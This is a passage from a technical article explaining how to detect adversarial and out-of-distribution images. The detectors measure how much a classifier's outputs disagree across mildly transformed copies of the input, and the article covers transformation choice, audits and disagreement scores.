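# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs by comparing a model's responses to transformed copies of the input

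## What the method does and the terms it needs

A neural network that classifies images returns an answer for every image it receives. Some of those answers are worthless, because somebody altered the image on purpose to cause an error or because the image shows something for which the network has no class. A detector is a check that runs alongside the network and flags such inputs, so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over. One family of detectors runs the network on the original image and on several slightly changed copies, such as a mirror image or a mildly blurred version. These changes should not change the right answer, so the detector flags the image if the network's responses differ too much.

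Three images illustrate the kinds of input a detector must tell apart. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. GoogLeNet classified it as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The second image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The third image is a hypothetical photograph of a wildflower that belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet can only choose among those classes, so any label it gives the flower is wrong.

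A good detector lets the first image through and flags the other two. It does not recover the answer "panda" from the attacked image, and what happens after a flag depends on the system using the detector. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), which set the pattern for this method, suggests that a drone could return to base when it encounters a suspicious image, and that an online service could use flags to identify and block malicious clients.

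### What the network computes

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 4.0 for panda, 2.5 for gibbon and 1.0 for bear. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability the network assigns to that class. In the example, the probabilities are 78.6% for panda, 17.5% for gibbon and 3.9% for bear. The softmax confidence is the largest probability, 78.6%. The margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest logits, which is 1.5 in the example. This difference must shrink to zero before the answer can change from panda to gibbon.

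A representation, or embedding, is the vector of activations that a model computes for an input at a chosen layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the layer just before the logits produces 2,048 numbers per image, and two photographs of pandas will usually produce similar vectors. A detector can compare the representations of an image's transformed copies as well as the model's final answers for them.

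### Attacked and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers usually start from an image that the model classifies correctly and limit how much the attacker may change it, because an attacker with no limit could replace it with a picture of something else. This limit is called the perturbation budget. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, a pixel of brightness 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Some attacks use a different kind of limit. One that Xu and colleagues ran on ImageNet pictures altered only 0.3% of the pixels, but changed the brightness of some of them by about 90% of the full range.

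The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An uninformed attacker targets the classifier without knowing about the detector, while an informed attacker knows about both and tries to evade both, which is called an adaptive attack. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) calls these attackers "zero knowledge" and "perfect knowledge" adversaries, and places those with partial knowledge between them.

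An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind absent from the training data, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data and far-OOD inputs do not. The standard example is a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, counts CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for this model because its pictures also show particular objects, but from different classes. It counts house numbers, handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

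The division into near-OOD and far-OOD data is much less natural for ImageNet, because its 1,000 varied classes leave little that is clearly near or far in meaning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the ImageNet groups as split by how hard detection turned out to be. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD data partly because of how the groups were defined, whereas the same gap on CIFAR-10 is an empirical finding.

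### How to grade a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means the input is more suspicious. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose four normal images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.9. The bad image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score normal inputs as more suspicious than bad ones.

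AUROC describes the ranking, but a working detector also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.4, the example detector catches both bad images but also flags one normal image in four. Its false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs it flags, is therefore 25%. Even a 5% rate can be a nuisance, because a service that handles 10,000 normal images a day would raise 500 false alarms daily.

### Why softmax confidence is not enough

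The detector that needs the least computation flags any input on which the model has low confidence. It uses only the forward pass (one run of the model on one input) that produced the answer. It often works tolerably on unfamiliar images, but it can fail completely against attacks, as the panda example suggests, because the model gave the wrong answer with far more confidence than the right one.

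Goodfellow and colleagues explain how this can happen with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Let an attacker move every value by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by

$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and an average weight of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5, and no single pixel has changed visibly. In the three-class example above, a rise a fraction of that size in the gibbon logit would wipe out the margin of 1.5 and leave the network almost certain of the wrong class. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. A network that they attacked on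 CIFAR-10 got 87% of the altered images wrong, and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

Xu and colleagues also measured an ImageNet model's mean confidence, which was 75% on normal test images and 99.7% on images from one iterative attack. Not every attack produces such high confidence. An attack designed to find the smallest change that causes an error left their CIFAR-10 model at 73% confidence, compared with 92% on normal images, so a confidence check has some chance of catching it.

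The most direct test comes from Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks and treated low confidence as the sign of an attack. The AUROC was 0.37 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At 8/255, the attacked image had lower confidence than the clean image in only about 2% of pairs.

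Flagging unusually high confidence instead of low confidence would detect this attack very well but fail on house numbers, a far-OOD set. On the same networks, low confidence detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.89, so the reversed rule would score 0.11. It would also flag the clearest normal pictures first. A single confidence rule applied to one forward pass cannot cover both cases, which is the reason for running more passes.

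### The procedure in five steps

A task-preserving transformation changes the input in a way that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A view is one transformed copy of the input. The method runs as follows, with Kalita and Singh's set-up as the example.

1. Make K views of the input. Kalita and Singh make six: a rotation by two degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint random noise, a light blur and JPEG compression.
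2. Run the model on the original and on every view. This takes K + 1 forward passes, so seven.
3. Compare the model's response to each view with its response to the original. The response can be the predicted class, the class probabilities, the logits or a representation.
4. Reduce these comparisons to one disagreement score, a single number that says how much the responses differ across the views. A crude choice is the share of views on which the predicted class changes. If four of the six views change it, the score is 0.67.
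5. Compare the score with a threshold and flag the input if the score is higher. The threshold comes from a calibration set, which consists of normal inputs held back from training. With a threshold of 0.3, the input in step 4 gets a flag, and a panda whose class changes on one view out of six (0.17) does not.

*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) describes the simplest version of the method, which runs the model on an image and a single view, meaning one transformed copy. It treats the image as altered if the two predictions differ, so it needs no graded score.

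None of the steps requires retraining the model or having examples of attacks. Not needing examples is an advantage because a detector trained on known attacks may learn little beyond the quirks of those attacks. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, stress that their version works with any pretrained classifier.

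They also found that the model's responses vary across views for ordinary images it misclassifies, although less than for attacked images. A flag therefore shows that the model's response to an input is unstable, but not why. The image may come from an attacker or an unfamiliar source, or it may be a normal picture that is hard for the model to classify.

### Two hypotheses about why it should work

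There are two reasons to expect a signal, one concerning the attacker's perturbation and the other the model's training. Both are hypotheses to test. Because they are separate, a detector could do well on attacks and poorly on unfamiliar data, or the reverse.

The first hypothesis is that task-preserving transformations partly undo an adversarial perturbation. In a linear model of the attack, the perturbation works because the sign of each small pixel change is matched to the model's weights, so the effects add up. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its effects cancel out on average. Blurring, compressing or slightly shifting the image disrupts the match between changes and weights, which should greatly lower the wrong class's score. An unaltered image of a panda should still be classified as a panda after the same transformation, because recognizing a panda does not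 depend on exact pixel values.

Xu and colleagues tested this by smoothing attacked images with a filter that replaces each pixel by the median of a 2-by-2 window. On ImageNet pictures, averaged over nine attacks, the share of attacked images that the model classified correctly rose from 3% to 68%. Accuracy on normal images fell from 70% to 65%. The average hides a wide spread, however. For the two simplest attacks, smoothing restored the right answer for fewer than 30% of the images. (Detection needs less than restoration: it is enough that the response moves.)

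Two further results are consistent with this. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) reports a test of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with more and more of the fine detail removed. The representations of clean pictures and of pictures with ordinary random noise stayed stable, while those of attacked pictures changed abruptly. Kalita and Singh saw a related effect without any attacker. On pictures degraded by noise, instability under blur alone identified the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Their explanation is that blur removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

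The hypothesis does not always hold. An OpenAI web page on adversarial examples describes research in which people printed adversarial images on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still mistook a washer for a safe. The perturbation survived even though printing and photographing an image is a much harsher transformation than a light blur. How fragile a perturbation is depends on how the attacker made it, so an informed attacker may be able to make a sturdier one.

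The second hypothesis is that a model learns invariance from its training data and may not have it on other inputs. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. Engineers usually train for it by augmentation, which means adding flipped, shifted or rotated copies of images to the training set. If the model is invariant only on images like those in training, its outputs should disagree more across transformed copies of an unfamiliar image.

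Some experiments support this. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) tested whether augmentation on CIFAR-10 teaches networks to tolerate shifts of any image or only of images that resemble the training ones, and the results favored the latter. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits in four orientations and compared it with a network whose design guarantees the same output for all four. Accuracy was nearly equal, 94.0% against 94.6%. But on a measure of whether the same parts of a digit drive the decision in each orientation, where 1 is perfect agreement, the first network scored 0.17 and the second 1.00. The first network had learned a separate set of features for each orientation, and its invariance broke down quickly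 when the inputs changed. Because the experiment used only digits and a small network, it is unclear how far the finding applies to large models.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, found that invariance learned through augmentation carries over mildly to corrupted versions of familiar images. On images from a completely different domain, networks could look stable because they hardly respond to such images at all. Networks with random weights were sometimes more invariant than trained ones. An input that the model hardly responds to gets a low disagreement score and passes as normal, so the method could miss the inputs furthest from the training data.

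Bahat and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained with mirrored copies and one without, and found no meaningful difference in how well mirroring exposed errors. They reason that augmentation need not make a network respond alike to an image and its mirrored copy, because the network may simply learn the copy as another member of the class. The result also suggests that augmentation is not the main reason responses to normal images stay stable under mirroring. That stability may come more from ordinary photographs showing objects facing both ways. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) treat consistency between views as "an empirical cue rather than an invariance guarantee".

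### Detecting is different from averaging

Test-time augmentation, an older technique, also runs a model on several views of one input. *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes it as combining predictions over simple transformations such as flips, crops and changes of color. Test-time augmentation aims to improve the model's answer, while a detector is used to decide whether to accept it.

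Test-time augmentation and detection can treat the same numbers very differently. Suppose a model gives "panda" the probabilities 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 on three copies of one image, and 0.99, 0.95 and 0.16 on three copies of another. Both average 0.70, so test-time augmentation treats the images alike, but a detector should be much more likely to flag the second. Some averaging schemes, including the one in *Class-Invariant Test-Time Augmentation for Domain Generalization*, drop the low-confidence views before combining the rest. For the second image, that would discard the 0.16, the only evidence that something may be wrong with the input.

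For finding ordinary mistakes on normal images, averaging confidence over the views may well be a better use of the extra passes than measuring disagreement. On their 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.939 using averaged confidence, 0.920 using confidence from a single pass and 0.904 using a disagreement score. The averaged score used flips and two-pixel shifts, while the disagreement score used the six views listed earlier, so the difference between them may come partly from the views. It is still plausible, as they argue, that averaging improves the model's estimate, while disagreement on normal data is mostly a noisier version of the information already in the model's confidence.

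### Where the method comes from

In 2018 Xu and colleagues presented feature squeezing, which compares the model's output on an image with its output on copies that have fewer colors or less fine detail. In 2019 Bahat and colleagues used everyday changes such as mirroring, and applied the same test to attacks and ordinary mistakes. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) describes the form that several such detectors share: measure the distance between the features of the original and of each transformed copy, aggregate the distances and apply a threshold. *iDECODe* (2022) extended the idea to out-of-distribution images and sounds. It relies on equivariance, where the output changes in step with the input, as a box drawn around a dog should turn when the picture turns. By 2026 detectors often combined disagreement with other signals. *AEGIS* (2026) criticizes most transformation-based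 detectors for relying on a limited set of instability measures. Gursoy and Mansard combine consistency between views with two other signals on ImageNet-scale models, and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the similarity between an image's embedding and those of its transformed copies as one feature of a larger profile. Kalita and Singh examined when disagreement adds anything to softmax confidence and found that it mostly does not, except on noisy or attacked images, where the confidence itself is misleading.

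## Choosing transformations that leave the answer unchanged

The transformations limit how well this kind of detector can work, and each one must meet two competing requirements. It must preserve the correct answer and barely change the model's response to a normal input, or the detector will constantly raise false alarms. It must also change the response to a suspicious input, or the detector will have nothing to detect. An exact copy meets the first requirement but not the second, while a blur heavy enough to turn every photograph into a gray smear changes the responses to normal and attacked images alike.

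*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) looks for transformations that remove the adversarial perturbation but keep enough information to classify the image. Its purpose is to clean images rather than flag them. In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022), Liu, Zhao and colleagues adapt these two aims to detection, where a transformation should change the prediction significantly on an adversarial example and leave it unchanged on a normal one.

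### Invariance and equivariance

In symbols, a function $f$ is invariant to a transformation $T$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

and equivariant if

$$f(T(x)) = T'(f(x))$$

Here $T'$ is the change in the output that corresponds to $T$. If the box around a dog spans columns 10 to 40 of a picture 100 columns wide, it should span columns 60 to 90 in the mirrored picture. A class label has no position to mirror, so equivariance reduces to invariance for a classifier, as Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*.

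Even when shifting an image leaves the answer unchanged, the feature maps in the early layers of a convolutional network shift with the image, a property called equivariance. Comparing these maps position by position therefore gives a large difference even when the input is normal. With geometric views, it is safer to compare the logits or a late layer that has already averaged over positions.

Whether a transformation changes the correct answer is a separate question from whether it changes the model's answer. Gursoy and Mansard report that mirroring left the prediction unchanged on 90.0% to 96.8% of normal ImageNet pictures, depending on the network, and that a mild crop did so on 86.3% to 95.2%. They call this label preservation, but it measures the model's stability. A model that ignored the difference between left and right hands would give the same prediction for a hand and its mirror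 image, and one of those predictions would be wrong.

A transformation can also change the model's answer when the correct answer stays the same. Lindner and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on a benchmark of ImageNet objects that had been rotated and pasted onto new backgrounds. A rotated object still belongs to its class, but the network classified only 48.0% correctly. Some of the errors may come from the new backgrounds.

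### When a mirror image is safe

Gursoy and Mansard consider flips and mild crops usually safe for natural photographs, but not for classes that involve orientation, digits or readable text. A mirrored cat is still a cat, and photo collections contain plenty of cats facing either way. But a mirrored "b" reads as a "d", and a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Flips can also be unsafe for medical images. A mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a real though rare condition, and the correct answer would change for a model that identifies which lung has a shadow.

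*Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026) advises against flips in medical imaging if the model never saw flipped images in training or the body part is highly asymmetric. For two models of the brain's hippocampus that were trained without augmentation, it instead created the test-time views by applying random noise to a fifth of the image points.

When the input includes text, whether flipping the image is safe depends on the words. In *SIGMA* (2026), which pairs photographs with editing instructions, about 5.7% of the instructions contained wording such as "left" or "right" that becomes false when the image is mirrored. *SIGMA* skipped the flip for those examples only, and a detector could choose its transformations for each input in the same way.

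A transformation that leaves the correct answer unchanged may still change the model's answer. Tissue under a microscope has no natural up or down, but Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, found that averaging over 50 randomly changed copies cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on colon tissue from 87.0% to 55.4%. The network had trained on unaugmented images, and the copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, blur and color changes. This was a small, single-author study of images only 28 pixels wide, and the flips may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, a detector that compared this network's responses to those copies would find heavy disagreement on normal tissue.

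### Four kinds of transformation

**Denoising** transformations remove fine detail, where many perturbations are found. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood. If a checkerboard perturbation alternately raises and lowers pixels by 4 brightness levels, a 3-by-3 blur of width 0.5 pixels, which gives the central pixel 62% of the weight, shrinks those changes to about 1.3 levels. JPEG compression splits the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the fine ones most heavily.

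Bit-depth reduction allows fewer levels of brightness. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits, the new value is

$$\frac{\text{round}\big(x\,(2^i - 1)\big)}{2^i - 1}$$

Rounding pixel values to fewer bits can remove an attacker's changes to some pixels and enlarge the changes to others. With 4 bits, the allowed levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale are 17 apart. A pixel at 120 rounds to 119, and still does if an attacker raises it to 124, so rounding removes that change. A pixel at 126 also rounds to 119, but if the attacker raises it to 130, it rounds to 136, so a change of 4 becomes a change of 17.

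Geometric transformations such as flips, crops, shifts and rotations move the pattern relative to the network's weights. A flip loses no information. A crop discards the border and stretches the rest, while a rotation leaves empty corners and interpolates pixel values.

**Photometric** transformations change brightness or contrast. Making a picture 10% brighter also makes an adversarial perturbation 10% larger and leaves its pattern intact, so there is little reason to expect brightening to undo an attack.

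**Added noise** also leaves the perturbation in place. The noise's effects mostly cancel out, as the linear model of the attack predicts, so it mainly tests whether the input is close enough to a decision boundary for a small random change to move it across.

### What researchers have tried

Liu and colleagues divide transformations into pixel modifications, which change pixel values, and topological transformations, which change pixel coordinates. Feature squeezing modifies pixels, as do later detectors that discard high spatial frequencies or apply JPEG compression. Among detectors that use geometric changes, one rotated each image several times and trained a second classifier on the resulting predictions. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples* found that shear (slanting the picture) and shifts were the most effective of four geometric changes.

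Because these detectors differed in much besides their transformations, Liu and colleagues ran the transformations through one simple detector, which compares the class probabilities for an image and a single view. The model was Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and the three attacks were C&W, which looks for the smallest change that works, FGSM, which takes one step, and BIM, which takes many small steps. A selection of their results:

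| Single view | Normal images flagged | C&W caught | FGSM caught | BIM caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 9% | 100% | 78% | 32% |
| Horizontal flip | 12% | 99% | 80% | 41% |
| Vertical flip | 43% | 93% | 77% | 65% |
| Rotation by 10° | 13% | 96% | 78% | 52% |
| Rotation by 30° | 27% | 93% | 83% | 79% |
| Median filter | 12% | 99% | 77% | 53% |
| Maximum filter | 21% | 96% | 71% | 88% |
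| Reduction to 4 bits | 33% | 100% | 41% | 9% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 98% | 45% | 44% |

The two flips illustrate the first demand. Both keep every pixel, but the vertical flip changes the model's answer on normal images nearly four times as often, because photographs of upside-down objects are rare. The two rotations show that the demands can conflict. Rotating by 30 degrees instead of 10 raises the share of BIM images caught from 52% to 79%, but it also doubles the false alarms.

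Almost every transformation detects C&W images, because their perturbations are barely large enough to fool the model. Poisson noise, whose strength depends on each pixel's brightness, detected none of them. The average change in the model's output on those images was zero, so the noise may hardly have altered them. No transformation in the table works well against all three attacks. The figures also slightly overstate performance, since Liu and colleagues set each threshold using examples of the same attacks.

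They combined nine transformations in a small neural network, which raised the F1 score, a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.83 for the best single transformation to 0.92. But they trained the network on the same three attacks they tested it on, so it loses the advantage of needing no attack examples, and the gain may not carry over to other attacks.

### Six mild operators and their effects

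The most careful look at what such transformations do to normal images comes from Kalita and Singh, whose six views appeared in the outline of the procedure. They call their method the Decision Consistency Framework and each transformation an operator. The operators are deliberately mild:

- rotation by 2 degrees, with each new pixel copied from the nearest old one
- brightness multiplied by 1.1
- contrast multiplied by 1.1
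- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 levels out of 255
- a 3-by-3 blur of width 0.5 pixels
- JPEG compression at quality 75.

Before drawing conclusions from these operators, they measured how much each one changes the pixel values (the square root of the summed squared differences) and how often it changes the predicted class (the flip rate). The flip rates below are averages over four networks with frozen ImageNet weights and a new final layer for each dataset.

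| Operator | CIFAR-10: pixel distance | CIFAR-10: flips | STL-10: flips | Retinal scans: pixel distance | Retinal scans: flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 15.2 | 9.8% | 3.6% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness | 19.1 | 2.8% | 0.9% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Contrast | 7.6 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 1.8% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 2.2% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG | 9.3 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

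The amount a transformation changes the pixels is a poor guide to how many predictions it flips. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changes the pixels half as much as adjusting the brightness does, but flips nearly eight times as many predictions. Low resolution is probably part of the reason. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and contains only 16 JPEG blocks, so the fine detail that JPEG removes may be an ear or a wheel. On STL-10, where images are 96 pixels wide, JPEG flips only 5.1% of predictions.

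A detector that flagged any CIFAR-10 picture with at least one flip would falsely flag at least 21.7% of normal pictures, the rate for JPEG alone, and at most 52%, the sum of the column. This is a strong argument against such a crude rule, at least for frozen networks.

Rotation has a flip rate of zero on the retinal scans because the operator returns the same image. The scans are 28 pixels wide, so no pixel center is more than 13.5 pixels from the middle in either direction. Rotating by 2 degrees moves a pixel by at most 0.48 of a pixel along either axis, and copying from the nearest old pixel rounds this to zero. The same calculation suggests that rotating a CIFAR-10 picture shifts pixels only in the two outermost rows and columns on each side, so the 9.8% flip rate there is surprising.

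Flip rates also depend on the model. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares models trained on tissue images with general-purpose ones, using reflections and quarter turns. The embeddings of the transformed copies spread about equally far in both groups, but on one tissue collection the specialist models' predictions flipped 3.4 times less often. Their predictions had wider margins, so the same shift in the embedding was less likely to reach a decision boundary. A low flip rate therefore does not show that the model is invariant.

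Kalita and Singh checked whether the operators keep the correct class by giving a vision-language model 360 altered pictures and 60 untouched ones without the original labels. The model named the original class for all 420. The check had no human raters and left out the retinal scans, where a subtle change is most likely to matter. It also used only 20 pictures for each combination of operator and dataset. With no failures in 20 pictures, the true failure rate for any one combination could still be as high as 14%, although no failures in 360 puts the overall rate below about 1%.

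### How strong the change should be

Stronger operators separated good inputs from bad less clearly when Kalita and Singh tested five strengths on their 14 CIFAR-10 networks. They used a score that combines flips with changes in confidence to find the networks' own mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.903 at the mildest level and 0.755 at the strongest, compared with 0.920 for softmax confidence. Choosing the level with normal held-back images selected the mildest in 40 of 42 runs. The mildest level they tested was the setting listed above, so it is unknown whether an even gentler one would have done better.

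The sweep covers ordinary mistakes on normal images. Detecting an attack may require a stronger transformation, as the rotation results of Liu and colleagues suggest. Gursoy and Mansard varied the strength of a crop under ten attacks on ImageNet networks, and detection hardly changed. On ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.631 when the crop kept 80% of the image's width and height, 0.621 at 90% and 0.616 at 95%. On the three other networks, it varied by less than 0.002. These figures are for their complete detector, which uses disagreement between views as one of three signals, so they may hide part of the effect of crop strength.

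A reasonable starting point is the mildest setting that measurably changes the image. A stronger setting should be justified, for example by results on an attack the detector has to catch, and any comparison of the two settings should also count the extra false alarms.

### Fixed or random, and how many

A fixed transformation gives the same view of an image every time. A random one, such as noise or a crop at a random position, gives a different disagreement score on each run, so an image near the threshold may pass today and raise a flag tomorrow. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* recommends averaging this uncertainty away over many transformations. Averaging works slowly, because halving the random variation takes four times as many independent draws, each with its own forward pass. For a first version, fixed views are cheaper and easier to debug. (Randomness may have another use,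 as a defense against informed attackers.)

The evidence on how many views to use is thin, and it does not favor simply adding more. Gursoy and Mansard compared three pools under the same ten attacks:

| Views besides the original | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.613 | 0.729 | 0.630 | 0.681 |
| Flip and 90% crop | 0.621 | 0.721 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| Flip, crop and brightness | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.622 | 0.640 |

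Adding the brightness view helped slightly on ResNet-50 and hurt on the other three networks. This would be expected if changing the brightness barely affects the perturbation, because averaging in a view that responds weakly dilutes the signal from views that respond more strongly.

However, a score from very few views depends heavily on which views are used. Kalita and Singh ranked their combinations of model and dataset by average consistency, first with all six operators and then with fewer. The rank correlation with the full set, where 1 means the same order, averaged 0.44 for one operator, 0.68 for three and 0.88 for five. This means that disagreement scores from different sets of views are not comparable, although the result concerns ranking models, not detecting bad inputs.

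The variety of transformations probably matters more than their number. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) gives a sensible way to shorten a long list, though it aims to improve predictions rather than detect unusual inputs. Its set of 12 leaves out CutOut, which blanks a patch of the image and may hide the object. It also leaves out separate brightness, contrast and saturation changes because a combined color change already covers them. For a detector, two to six transformations of different kinds seem defensible, such as a flip, a light blur and a small crop rather than three strengths of blur.

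### Auditing the transformations

An audit needs normal images with known labels, the model, and no attacks at all.

1. Go through the classes and ask whether each transformation could turn one correct answer into another. Remove it if so, or skip it for the inputs concerned.
2. Run each transformation inside the real pipeline and compare the pixels before and after. Remove any that does nothing, as the 2-degree rotation did on the retinal scans. It costs a forward pass, and it makes every input look more stable than it is: with one dead view out of six, the share of flips can never exceed five sixths. Check whether resizing comes before or after the transformation, since this can decide whether it has any effect.
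3. Measure each transformation's flip rate and the model's accuracy on its views alone. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, set a similar condition for robot control, that each version of an input must predict the outcome equally well on its own. If accuracy drops sharply, weaken the transformation or remove it. A flip rate near zero is no reason for removal as long as the logits or the representation still move.
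4. Show people, or a vision-language model, a sample of views without the original labels. Include untouched images, and some in which the object is hidden. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) uses a control of this last type on the model itself: removing the part of the image that holds the evidence must reduce support for the correct answer. A judge who still names the right class for a hidden object is going by something else, such as the background. To put the rate of spoiled labels below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 views without a single failure, for each transformation.
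5. Repeat the measurements whenever the model or the source of images changes. JPEG was the most disruptive of the six operators on CIFAR-10, and on the retinal scans only the dead rotation flipped fewer predictions.

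## Measuring how much the copies disagree

Computing a single disagreement score requires a measure that compares the model's response to one copy with its response to the original, and a rule for combining the K comparisons. The measures below run from coarse ones, which discard most of the response, to fine ones, which keep more of it, including changes unrelated to an attack.

In the formulas, $x$ is the original input, $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are its views, $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted class.

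### Labels and confidence

The coarsest measure is the share of views on which the predicted class changes:

$$D_{\text{label}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_k) \neq \hat{y}(x)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. This score needs only the model's predicted labels, so it can be used when a service returns nothing else. But with six views the score can take only seven values, and most normal images score zero, so the threshold can't be set finely.

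A more serious weakness is that a label change depends on the margin as well as on how far the response moved. Let $\gamma$ be the margin on the original input and $\Delta$ the vector of changes in the logits between the original and one view. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can change only if

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

For another class to overtake the leader, the rise in its logit and the fall in the leader's must together cover the margin. The shortest such move changes both logits by the same amount. In the panda example, where the margin is 1.5, each logit moves by 0.75, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.06.

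On normal data, the label measure therefore mostly repeats what the margin shows. Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar margins and found that, within a group, the logits moved hardly any further for the model's mistakes than for its right answers (AUROC 0.515). Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability identified mistakes with an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than guessing. But attacked images often have a large margin, so a label change there means that the logits moved a long way.

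The change in softmax confidence gives a continuous score:

$$D_{\text{conf}}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|c(x) - c(x_k)\big|, \qquad c(x) = \max_j p_j(x)$$

This score misses a change of label if the confidence stays the same. If the model gives "panda" 80% on the original and "gibbon" 80% on a view, the score is zero. Kalita and Singh produced an extreme case by keeping dropout, which randomly switches off units, active at test time at a rate of 90%. The network then kept its label on only 25% of the views. Their published scores imply an average confidence change of about 0.30, while a measure that compares whole probability vectors gives about 0.56 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

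One fix is to track the probability of the original class on each copy, even when another class wins. Kalita and Singh instead average the label and confidence measures, so that the label term detects a change of class even when the confidence stays the same. Expressed as disagreement, their score is $\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{label}} + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{conf}}$. Tuning the weights on held-out images did not improve the results.

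### Distances between probability vectors

The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes over all classes:

$$\lVert p(x) - p(x_k) \rVert_1 = \sum_j \big|p_j(x) - p_j(x_k)\big|$$

The L1 distance between two probability vectors is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they put all their probability on different classes. Half of this distance is called the total variation distance. If the probabilities for panda, gibbon and bear go from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the L1 distance is 1.4, although the confidence in the top class is still 80%.

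Feature squeezing uses this distance. Xu and colleagues call each transformation a squeezer, because it maps many slightly different inputs onto one. Besides color reduction and the median filter, their squeezers include one that averages similar patches from different parts of the image. The score is the largest distance that any squeezer produces:

$$D_{\text{squeeze}}(x) = \max_k \lVert p(x) - p(x_k) \rVert_1$$

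Taking the maximum makes sense when each squeezer works against different attacks, since one strong response is then enough to flag the input. The drawback is that a normal picture gets the score of whichever squeezer damages it most.

Bahat and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with a mirror image as the only view:

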